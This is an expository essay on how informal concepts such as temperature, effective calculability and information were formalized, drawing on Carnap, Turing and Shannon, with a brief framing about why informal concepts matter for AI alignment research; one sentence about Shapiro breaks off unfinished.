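# Scientific ideas before mathematics: which informal concepts were formalized, which were not, and what this suggests for AI alignment

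## Informal concepts and what it means to formalize them

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) contains no equations. Darwin argued for evolution by natural selection in ordinary English, with evidence from pigeon breeding, fossils and island species, and biologists built a science on the book. Decades later, population geneticists wrote equations for how the frequency of a gene changes from one generation to the next. They may have completed a theory that Darwin had left unfinished, corrected one that was partly wrong, or added a new theory beside one that already worked.

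An informal framework is a set of connected concepts, stated in ordinary language and examples, that guides explanation and research without exact definitions. To formalize one of its concepts is to replace or supplement it with a mathematical definition from which people can derive results. Some concepts lost almost nothing when they were formalized. Others remain informal even in mature fields. For instance, judges still decide negligence cases by asking whether someone took reasonable care.

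Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Many of their concepts are still defined only in words, and they disagree about whether the field needs a mathematical theory. If Darwin's success without mathematics is typical, they can make a lot of progress without such a theory, but otherwise their informal concepts may prove inadequate just when they need to rely on them.

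### Measuring, modelling, defining, proving

Making a concept mathematical can mean any of four activities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Measuring means assigning numbers by a fixed procedure, such as reading a thermometer or scoring a test. Even an exact procedure can produce useless numbers. In the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described cases in which psychologists specified a test precisely, looked for laws connecting its scores with other quantities, found none, and dropped the concept.

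A model is a simplified mathematical system used to study a real one, and it need not define anything. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, discuss a formula by the economist Orley Ashenfelter that predicts the price of mature Bordeaux from summer temperatures, rain at harvest and rain the previous winter. Its forecasts are more than 90 percent accurate and clearly beat those based on the price of the young wine, which depends largely on expert tasters. But the formula does not explain what it means for a wine to be good.

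An exact definition, by contrast, fixes what falls under a concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This ruling excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets, with hardly any mathematics. A theory can also contain a good deal of mathematics and still not define its concepts, and Carnap's example was Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic. The axioms imply that 3 + 2 = 5, but infinitely many structures satisfy them, and they don't explain what "5" means in "I have 5 fingers on my right hand". Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell supplied that meaning by defining the numbers in terms of logic. Carnap found it surprising that this was so hard and came so late, when every child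 already understood the numbers and used them correctly.

Finally, someone can write a proof in a formal language so that a computer program can check every step. The program checks that the theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what anyone meant. If someone carelessly defines "prime" so that 1 qualifies, the program will still accept valid proofs about those "primes".

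Of the four activities, defining bears most directly on whether a formal concept is the same as the informal one, and it is the one Carnap tried to describe in general.

### Carnap's explication

Carnap called the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one *explication*. The old concept is the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. Before defining anything, one explains informally, with examples, which use of the word is at issue. Someone might explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the wider class that chemists call salts. The explication comes afterwards, when they replace "salt" in this sense with "NaCl".

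Because the starting point is inexact, Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explicatum is *correct*. One can ask how satisfactory it is, and he gave four criteria:

1. Similarity. People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness. Explicit rules govern its use and tie it into a system of scientific concepts.
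3. Fruitfulness. It helps in stating many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, theorems.
4. Simplicity. It is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

His main illustration was warmth. Everyday speech starts by classifying things as hot, warm or cold, then compares them (this is warmer than that). Science adds a quantity, temperature. For temperature to be similar enough to "warmer", things that feel warmer must usually have a higher temperature, though exceptions are allowed. Suppose a man enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer to him the second time, but the thermometer reads the same. He says that he *thought* the room was warmer and was mistaken, rather than that the thermometer is a bad guide to warmth. This shows that the meaning of "warmer" has changed from a sensation to a higher temperature.

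Carnap considered a definition of temperature closer to the senses, on which two things have the same temperature whenever nobody can feel a difference between them. He judged it possible but very inconvenient. The problem is probably more serious than inconvenience. Suppose a hundred bowls of water are lined up, each so slightly warmer than the last that nobody can feel the difference between neighbours. By this definition, each bowl has the same temperature as the next, so the first has the same temperature as the last, even though the first may be cold and the last scalding.

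The scientific concept of fish departs further from ordinary usage. The old word meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with that of a cold-blooded vertebrate that breathes through gills, which Carnap labelled *piscis* to keep the two apart. According to Carnap, the zoologists changed a rule of language, though discoveries about animals motivated the change. They did not refute the statement that whales are fish, which was true in the old sense. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales, but animals that live in water have so little in common that fewer general statements would have been true of them.

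So similarity and fruitfulness can conflict, and zoologists chose fruitfulness. Dutilh Novaes and Reck go further. They argue that an explicatum must differ from the old concept to teach us something the old concept could not, which makes the mismatch the aim of explication. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. Their claim seems a little too strong. Brun (2016) points out that Carnap was willing to accept an explicatum that applies to exactly the same things as the old concept, and that such an explicatum can still be fruitful because it connects the concept with others in the theory. Those connections are new, even though no familiar example has to be reclassified.

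A concept can also be more exact without being more fruitful, or the reverse. The abandoned psychological tests were exact but not fruitful. Brun observes that *piscis* would be the better concept for a zoologist even if its boundaries were as blurred as those of "fish".

Making a concept more exact often narrows what it covers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace this through ancient logic. Debaters in Plato's Academy argued by induction, by analogy and from examples. Aristotle defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what has been laid down, which excluded all three. His formal system was narrower still. It covered only arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "All A are B", "No A is B", "Some A is B" or "Some A is not B". Within those limits, he could show which forms of argument are valid. People went on arguing by analogy, but such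 arguments now belonged to the *residue*, the part of an informal concept that its accepted formal version leaves out.

### Changing the subject

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought this kind of loss defeats the purpose of formalizing concepts in philosophy. In 1963, he granted that scientists may replace their concepts as they like. But he argued that a philosophical puzzle about an everyday concept arises from that concept, so to offer an exact scientific one in its place is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who wishes they understood the human heart.

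Carnap replied that many such puzzles exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. Restating a problem in a better language may make it disappear, which is no loss if the wording created it. He also denied that everyday language has any special authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he held that people grow up with the languages they have by accident, and that precision developed so gradually that any line between natural and constructed languages is arbitrary.

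His own work on confirmation supplies a good case for the reply. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few harmless-looking assumptions about this relation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap eventually separated two concepts, using the probability of H given E, written P(H | E):

- E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold.
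- E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) > P(H), that is, if the evidence raises the probability of H.

The two senses can disagree. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a disappointing experiment lowers the probability of H from 0.95 to 0.9. H is still confirmed in the absolute sense, because its probability is above the threshold, even though the experiment counted against it. Some of Hempel's assumptions are plausible for one concept and some for the other, and the absurd result comes from mixing them. The puzzle in this case did come from the wording. Carnap admitted in the second edition that he had not kept the two concepts apart throughout the first, so careful people can confuse them too.

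One success doesn't show that all philosophical puzzles are like this. By Brun's sensible criterion, a new concept changes the subject only if it can't do the job that people wanted the old one for. Botanists exclude strawberries and blackberries from the berries and include bananas and aubergines, which changes the subject for a cook but not for a botanist. (Similarity between the old and new concepts can't just mean that they apply to the same objects. Set theorists have identified the number 2 with {{∅}} and also with {∅, {∅}}, which are different sets, and either works for arithmetic.) Brun allows that Strawson's objection still applies where the everyday concept is itself the thing under study. Arguably it also applies where people can't yet say what job the concept was doing, because then nobody can check that the substitute does it.

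### Open texture

Strawson's complaint was about what an exact definition leaves out. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, a former member of the Vienna Circle, had raised a different problem. He argued that a definition that looks exact today may not settle future cases. His example was gold, which chemists can define, say by the characteristic lines of its spectrum, and no one doubts how to use the word. Now suppose someone found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but emitted a new sort of radiation. Neither the definition nor past usage would settle whether it was gold. Such things do not happen, but they could, and Waismann thought this was enough to show that we have never defined the concept for every possible case. He called this *open texture*.

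Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies.

Vagueness and ambiguity both differ from open texture. "Pink" and "heap" are vague because competent speakers hesitate over some cases we already know about, and a stipulation can deal with those cases. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "True" is ambiguous because it means one thing in "true sentence" and another in "true friend", and the remedy is to say which one is meant. A word with open texture may be neither vague nor ambiguous in any situation that has yet come up. "Mother" was like that until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and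 a third to bring it up. There was no fact about which of them was the real mother, and people coined new terms such as "gestational mother".

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as merely the possibility of vagueness, and for poorly explaining vagueness as fluctuating use. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether one is a kind of the other. Either way, vagueness and open texture differ in practice. A committee can quickly make "tall" more precise, but it can't write a rule for a case that none of its members has imagined.

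A more serious objection is that gold was a bad example. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, 79, and many philosophers hold that words like "gold" pick out real divisions in nature, so further research will settle any odd case. On that view, the radiating substance is gold if its atoms have 79 protons and not otherwise. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that this answer works only in worlds with basic divisions like ours, and that people often classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, although biologists group them with oranges. For concepts like these, there may be no hidden fact for research to find.

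The history of the word "polyhedron" suggests that even mathematical concepts can have open texture, although Waismann thought they did not. Leonhard Euler's formula states that the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Earlier usage had not settled whether this solid was a counterexample or not a polyhedron at all, so mathematicians had to decide. Axioms and definitions may close such gaps. Zayton (2022), in *Open texture, rigor, and proof*, accepts that formalization might remove open texture from a mathematical theory in this way, but argues that doing so has a drawback. Even with a closed definition, people still have to judge whether some new thing in the world is an instance of it.

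### Four questions for any case

Temperature was formalized long ago, so it is a convenient test case for the questions we would ask about any other concept.

People could sort and rank things using the informal concepts "warm" and "warmer", and the ranking was good enough for thermometer makers to check their instruments against it.

At constant pressure, the volume of a gas rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. Nobody could have stated or tested that law using only the informal concepts "warm" and "warmer".

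The residue includes how the room feels to a man who has just come in from the cold. Under Carnap's explication, his impression counts as a mistake, which is right for physics but less obviously right for deciding how much to heat the room. Part of a residue can later get its own formula. Meteorologists calculate wind chill from air temperature and wind speed because air temperature alone is a poor guide to how cold people will feel.

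And who still uses the informal version? Nearly everyone, including physicists when they are choosing a coat.

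## Effective calculability before and after Turing

Mathematicians have probably formalized the idea of a method anyone can follow by rote, such as long division, as completely as any other informal concept. Logicians call such a method *effective*, and a function *effectively calculable* if some effective method gives its value for every input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it gives the result after finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake; a person with unlimited time and paper can in principle carry it out using only paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. Before electronic computers, thousands of people worked as "computers", doing this kind of calculation for a living.

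Nobody had defined "insight" or "ingenuity", but for two thousand years this caused no problems. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an example. For 252 and 105, dividing 252 by 105 leaves 42, dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. The remainders shrink at every step, so the process must end. The common divisors of 252 and 105 are the same as those of 105 and 42, and the same holds at each later step, so the answer is right. Anyone who has followed this can see that the method is effective, without a definition of "effective".

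### Why a negative answer needed a definition

In 1928 the Göttingen mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. They wanted an effective method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and mathematicians can state the axioms of many theories in it. With such a method, they could determine by rote whether a statement follows from those axioms. Hilbert and Ackermann called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution.

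If they had been right, someone could have published the method and others could have checked it, as with Euclid's. But proving that no such method exists requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. As Shagrir points out in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, logicians could not give a negative answer without an exhaustive account of what is effectively computable.

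The *primitive recursive* functions are those that one can build from very simple functions, such as adding 1, by combining functions and by defining each value from the one before. For example, addition is repeated adding of 1, and multiplication is repeated addition. Some people thought that the primitive recursive functions were all the computable functions until 1928, when Ackermann described a function that a person could compute by rote but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

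A general method called diagonalization also produces such exceptions. We can list the definitions of all primitive recursive functions of one number, call the functions they define f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by looking up the nth definition, using it to work out fₙ(n) and adding 1. But g differs from every function on the list, since it differs from fₙ at n. For any proposed list of the computable functions, the same method seems to give a computable function that is not on it.

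### Church's proposal and Gödel's objection

At Princeton, Alonzo Church had invented the lambda calculus, in which one calculates by repeatedly substituting expressions into one another. He meant it as part of a new foundation for mathematics. That larger system turned out to be inconsistent, but his student Stephen Kleene found that a great many functions were *lambda-definable*, meaning that one could calculate them this way. According to Soare's *Computability and Recursion*, Church suggested to Kurt Gödel around March 1934 that the effectively calculable functions are the lambda-definable ones. Gödel called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He thought it might be better to write down axioms stating the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and see what followed.

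In his Princeton lectures that spring, Gödel introduced his own definition, based on a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. A function is *general recursive* if there is a set of equations from which one can derive exactly one value for each input, by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. Zach notes in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that Gödel at first wanted only to make the notion of a recursive function precise, not to give an account of effective calculability. Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones.

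In April 1935 Church announced that the effectively calculable functions were the general recursive functions, and in 1936 he published this claim as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Gödel was still not convinced that the claim was true.

Church argued that a calculation proceeds in steps, and that if each step is recursive, so is the whole calculation. But he gave no good reason why each step must be recursive. He only remarked that otherwise it was hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning. Anyone who doubted that effective methods are always recursive would presumably have the same doubt about their steps.

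### Turing's human computer

Alan Turing heard about the decision problem in a Cambridge lecture course in 1935. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he asked what a person can do while computing a number, instead of looking for a formalism that covered all known examples.

The person writes symbols on paper, which we can imagine divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. A long tape of squares would work as well as a two-dimensional page. The number of different symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too slightly for the person to tell them apart. This limit doesn't restrict what the person can express, because people can use strings of symbols in place of new ones, just as they write 17 with two digits.

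A person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. To observe more squares, the person has to look several times, and each time they can move their attention only a limited distance along the tape. People can jump farther when the place they want has a label, as when a mathematician turns straight back to Theorem 12. Turing replied that he could allow for such jumps without upsetting the theory, because there are only finitely many short labels. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper would have to compare the labels digit by digit, which would take many steps.

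Turing also assumed that only finitely many of the person's "states of mind" matter. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Anything too complicated to keep in mind can be written on the tape. This assumption is his most debatable, and he offered a way around it. If the person stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue, the note can replace the state of mind.

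Finally, Turing split the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. At each step the person changes at most one symbol or shifts their attention, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state determine the step, so a finite table can describe the whole method, with an entry for each combination of state and observed symbols. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device that follows such a table. In its standard form it reads one square and moves one square at a time, but it can imitate a person with a wider view by taking more steps. Turing's first example has four states. It prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square, and returns to the first state, so it prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

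The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow the machine's table of instructions by rote. Shagrir divides Turing's argument into a premise and a theorem. The premise is that a person computing by rote has certain limits, and the theorem is that a Turing machine can do whatever is possible within them. The theorem is ordinary mathematics, but the premise is not, and Turing admitted that arguments of this kind are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

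### A problem that no machine can solve

Each table is finite, so Turing could encode it as a whole number. He considered machines that print sequences of 0s and 1s, and called those that print digits forever *circle-free*. The others print only finitely many digits, then either get stuck or keep running without printing more.

Suppose a machine D could determine from any machine's number whether that machine was circle-free. Then we could build a machine H that uses D to test the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. Whenever H finds the number of a circle-free machine, it adds 1 to a running count r, calculates the first r digits of that machine's sequence, and writes down the rth.

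D always gives an answer, and a circle-free machine always has an rth digit to find, so H never gets stuck and is therefore circle-free. But H eventually reaches its own number. D must then report that H is circle-free, and H must calculate the rth digit of its own sequence, which is the digit it is about to write. To find that digit, H has to simulate its own work up to this point, and the simulated H has to do the same, without end. H never writes another digit, so it is not circle-free. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist.

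Turing derived from this that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A machine that solved the decision problem could therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no such machine exists. Church had reached the same negative result a few months earlier using lambda-definability.

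Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem is about machines. Hilbert had asked for a method, and only the Church–Turing thesis connects the two, as Turing acknowledged. Hilbert and Ackermann accepted the answer and removed their optimistic prediction from the 1938 edition of their textbook. (The result doesn't prevent a machine from proving a great many particular theorems, as AI systems now do. It rules out a single method that decides every formula.)

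### Why the thesis convinced people

The usual evidence for the thesis is that independent definitions agree. Lambda-definability, general recursiveness and Turing machines look very different, but they define the same functions. Boker and Dershowitz note in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (2022) that every general-purpose model of computation since then, including modern programming languages, also defines these functions.

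In *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) consider this evidence weak. They quote the logician Georg Kreisel's question, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" The inventors of all these definitions may have overlooked the same thing. The history supports this view. Two very different definitions already agreed when Church published, yet Gödel remained unconvinced. He changed his mind only when he saw Turing's analysis, and later called the resulting definition "correct and unique". Church also conceded that Turing's definition made the connection with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

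The agreement still shows that the class of functions does not depend on a particular notation. Better evidence, in my view of what Shapiro (2025) describes in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*

Diagonalization, which produces a calculable function outside the primitive recursive functions, does not produce one outside the Turing-computable functions. A Turing machine may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may have no value there. Suppose we list all the machines and define g(n) as the nth machine's output on n, plus 1. If the nth machine runs forever on n, then g(n) has no value either. So g can be on the list without contradiction, because the machine that computes g runs forever when given its own number. Making g differ from every function on the list would require determining whether the nth machine runs forever on n, and no machine can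 do this for every n.

Gödel later complained that Turing had ignored the mind's continuing development, which might increase the number of its distinguishable states without limit. Kleene answered that one person must be able to explain an algorithm completely to another before anyone uses it. Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, thinks that Gödel had not changed his mind about the thesis. Gödel accepted Turing's account of mechanical procedures but doubted that human thought is limited to them, which is not part of the thesis.

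Mathematicians still use the informal notion of effective calculability. They often describe in words a method for computing a function, conclude by Church's thesis that the function is recursive, and skip the tedious construction of a machine or a set of equations.

### Proof or choice?

Kleene held that nobody could prove the thesis, because effective calculability is a vague, intuitive notion. But vagueness alone can't rule out a proof. Smith points out that textbooks use this informal notion to prove that some effectively calculable functions are not primitive recursive. The question is whether an equally compelling argument exists for the thesis.

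Dershowitz and Gurevich took up Gödel's old suggestion and offered four postulates:

1. An algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference what its elements are called.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step requires an unlimited search through the current state.
4. At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

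They proved from a precise version of these postulates that every numerical function an algorithm computes is recursive. The fourth postulate looks much like the conclusion. Boker and Dershowitz grant that the 2008 version is somewhat circular, and they prefer an equivalent one that allows only finite data at the start. Critics also object that the proof only shifts the dispute to whether the postulates cover every effective method. Any proof from axioms does this, but here it helps because a sceptic has to say which of four short statements is false.

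In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts the thesis but argues that Turing's account is circular as an analysis of what computability means. Turing machines operate on symbols, so we have to specify which numbers the symbols stand for. Suppose we gave even numerals to all the machines that eventually stop and odd numerals to the rest. A machine could then "decide" whether another machine stops by checking the last digit of its numeral. To exclude this notation, we have to require that people can compute which numeral stands for which machine, which relies on the concept we were trying to explain. This is a problem for the analysis of the concept, but it gives no reason to doubt that the thesis picks out the right functions.

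In *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, Shapiro (2006) argued that the notion of computability had open texture in the 1930s, meaning that existing usage left some cases undecided, and that mathematicians later sharpened it. Some early critics denied that a function was computable if nobody could ever finish the calculation, as is the case for Ackermann's function even with inputs as small as 5 and 5. Another difficulty concerns functions that have no value for some inputs. The standard definition allows a method to run forever on those inputs, but the philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley think it should report that there is no value. Shapiro says that earlier usage did not settle the matter, and that the standard definition prevailed because it was fruitful.

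Smith replies that people first refined a loose idea of what one can compute into the idea of effective calculability, making choices such as ignoring how long a calculation takes. They then identified effective calculability with Turing computability, which may have involved no choice. Smith's distinction between these two steps seems right. Shapiro's examples concern what people decided to formalize. Turing machines can represent Oliver and Smiley's convention as easily as the standard one, so the disagreement over it doesn't count against the thesis.

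### From people to machines

Shagrir argues that the informal notion has changed since 1936. Church and Turing meant calculation by a person, but computer scientists now usually mean calculation by any finite machine. For example, a 1979 textbook he quotes compares Turing machines with "our intuitive notion of a computer".

Turing's argument depends on the limits of human perception and memory, so it doesn't automatically apply to machines. A machine could have any number of parts working at once, which would let it examine far more squares than a person can. In 1980 Turing's former student Robin Gandy gave a separate argument from physics. He assumed a lower limit on the size of a device's parts and an upper limit on the speed of signals, and proved that a discrete mechanical device with these limits can compute only what a Turing machine can. His proof does not cover analogue devices, and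 critics doubt that his principles fit quantum physics.

If someone built a device that could compute something no Turing machine can, Hilbert's decision problem would still have no solution in the sense he intended, because he wanted a method that people could carry out. But many textbooks use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for the claim that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine can, so readers may think that Turing's analysis of a clerk with a pencil establishes what physical devices can compute.

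### Efficient calculation

The thesis concerns which functions people can compute, not how they compute them or how long it takes. Two programs can sort a list in completely different ways and still compute the same function, and a method counts as effective even if it would take billions of years to finish.

Gödel saw that time mattered to the decision problem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, quoted in *godels lost letter* (2009), he asked how quickly a machine could tell whether a formula has a proof of length n. If the number of steps grew slowly enough, mathematicians could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. A fast method for proofs of limited length would therefore give them much of what Hilbert wanted, despite Turing's theorem. Zach notes that the letter had no influence on computational complexity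 theory, which others developed independently.

In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed *polynomial time* as a mathematical counterpart for "efficiently computable". A method runs in polynomial time if it takes at most c·nᵏ steps on an input of length n, for some fixed c and k. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor runs in polynomial time. For two 100-digit numbers it takes at most about 500 divisions, whereas trying every possible divisor could take around 10¹⁰⁰.

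The definition has mathematical advantages. If an efficient method uses another efficient method for each of its steps, the combination still runs in polynomial time. The choice of machine also seems to matter little. Boker and Dershowitz describe an *extended* Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine is at most polynomially slower than any other effective means of doing the same computation. This thesis is less secure than the original, because a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer.

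But the fit with the informal notion is much looser. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, so by definition it is efficient. Yet for an input of length 2 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would keep a computer performing a billion billion steps per second busy for about 40,000 years. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential and therefore inefficient by the same definition, but for an input of length 1,000 it needs only about a thousand steps. It is faster than the n¹⁰⁰ algorithm for every length from 2 to roughly 174,000, and beyond that nobody could finish either calculation.

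An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is plainly useless, so polynomial time is not what people mean by "efficient". No similar example counts against the Church–Turing thesis. Computer scientists keep the definition because such examples are rare among the problems they care about. When a natural problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, the exponent is usually small, or somebody soon finds an algorithm with a smaller one. The definition also excludes some useful algorithms. The simplex method for linear programming, which businesses use to plan production and transport, takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed inputs but is usually fast in practice. Edmonds himself warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back algorithms that fail to meet it. Engineers who need to know whether a program is fast enough still time it on the inputs they expect.

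## Information before and after Shannon

Telegraph engineers sent information efficiently for a century before anyone had a good measure of it. When Samuel Morse designed his dot-and-dash code in 1832, he gave the shortest symbols to the most common letters, judging how common each letter was by how much type a printer's office kept for it. Cherry (1951) reports in *A History of the Theory of Information* that the printer had 12,000 pieces of type for E, 9,000 for T and 200 for Z. E became a single dot, while rare letters such as Q and Z got longer sequences. Other early codes had short symbols for whole phrases, such as birthday greetings.

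People could check with a watch that these codes saved time, but they couldn't work out how much time the best possible code would save, because there was no unit of information. In 1953 Jerome Wiesner, who directed an electronics laboratory at MIT, said that communication engineers had been like petroleum engineers without the gallon as a unit of measurement. Varshney's *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* quotes him as saying that the communication engineers had "intuitive feelings" about the matter but no clear understanding.

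### Nyquist and Hartley

Harry Nyquist, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, studied how fast a telegraph line could carry what he called "intelligence" in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924). Suppose the sender transmits a fixed number of electrical pulses per second, and each pulse can take any of m different current values. Nyquist's formula for the speed is

W = K log m,

where K depends on the number of pulses per second. With four current values the line is twice as fast as with two, since log 4 is twice log 2, and with eight it is three times as fast. So each further gain in speed takes more and more current values, and the receiver has to tell them all apart.

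Four years later Ralph Hartley, also at Bell, proposed a general measure of information. He complained that the word, as commonly used, was "a very elastic term" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*). He described communication as a series of selections, each of which eliminates the other symbols the sender might have chosen. In "Apples are red", the first word eliminates other kinds of fruit, and the last eliminates other colours.

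A message of n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols is one of sⁿ possible messages. Hartley defined the quantity of information as the logarithm of that number:

H = n log s.

The logarithm makes H proportional to the length of the message. If there are N possible 10-letter messages, there are N² possible 20-letter messages, but H only doubles. Engineers wanted two telegrams to count as twice as much information as one.

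Hartley based his measure of information on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations", according to the abstract of *Transmission of Information* (1928). How much someone learns from a telegram depends on which languages they read and what they already know, but an engineer comparing two cables needs a number that doesn't change with the reader.

But Hartley's 1928 formula gives an E and a Z the same amount of information, because it uses the number of possible symbols but not how often each one occurs. It therefore could not explain why Morse's code, which dates from 1832, saved time. The formula also leaves out noise, the random disturbances that corrupt a signal. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), the Bell engineer John Pierce described Hartley's idea as very modern but not much help with the hard problems of the time.

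### Entropy

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, kept Hartley's idea of selection and added probabilities. A symbol that occurs with probability p carries log₂(1/p) *bits*, so rare symbols carry more than common ones. The *entropy* of a source is the average over its symbols:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ).

One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces four letters, each chosen independently of the others.

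| Letter | Probability | Bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. Hartley's formula gives log₂ 4 = 2, which is correct only if all four letters are equally likely.

The code in the last column achieves the lower figure. No letter's code is the beginning of another's, so the receiver can read 0100110 only as ABAC. A thousand letters take about 1,750 binary digits, compared with 2,000 if every letter had a two-digit code. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer binary digits per letter than the entropy, so engineers could now work out how close a code like Morse's came to the best possible one. He put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50 per cent, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters.

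He also proved that entropy is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements: it changes continuously with the probabilities, it rises with the number of options when all are equally likely, and its total stays the same when a choice is split into two successive choices. Gödel had wanted this kind of argument from axioms for effective calculability. But Shannon said that his theory did not need the proof, and that the "real justification" of his definitions would be their implications. In Carnap's terms, he defended entropy for its fruitfulness, not its similarity to the everyday notion of information.

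### Reliable messages on an unreliable line

The most important of those implications concerns noise. If a line carries 0s and 1s and flips 11 per cent of them at random, each digit delivers less than 0.89 bits, even though 89 per cent arrive intact. Shannon used an extreme case to show why. If a line flipped half the digits at random, half would still be right, but the receiver could do equally well by ignoring the line and tossing a coin.

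The receiver's problem is that they don't know *which* digits are wrong. So Shannon subtracted the uncertainty about what was sent that remains once the receiver has seen what arrived. For the line that flips 11 per cent, this is

0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 bits per digit.

A perfect line would carry 1 bit per digit, so the *capacity* of this one is about half a bit. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem states that codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate below capacity, but at no rate above it.

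Engineers usually fought noise by increasing the power or repeating the message, which Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, compares to shouting for a beer several times in a crowded pub. On our line, sending every digit three times and taking the majority reduces errors from 11 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Sending it five times reduces them to 1.1 per cent, and it takes 25 repetitions to get below one in a million. With repetition, the message rate therefore falls towards zero as the error rate does. According to Shannon's theorem, with a suitable code, slightly more than two transmitted digits per message digit are enough for one error in a million, and also for one in a trillion.

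This is possible because a code can protect a long block of digits together. In a block of 1,000 digits, the line will flip about 110, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns of errors. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, there is room for nearly 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, each with its own set of likely garbled versions, with hardly any overlap between the sets. The receiver looks up which set the garbled block belongs to. Choosing among 2⁵⁰⁰ messages conveys 500 bits, or half a bit per digit. Longer blocks make the overlap smaller without reducing the rate.

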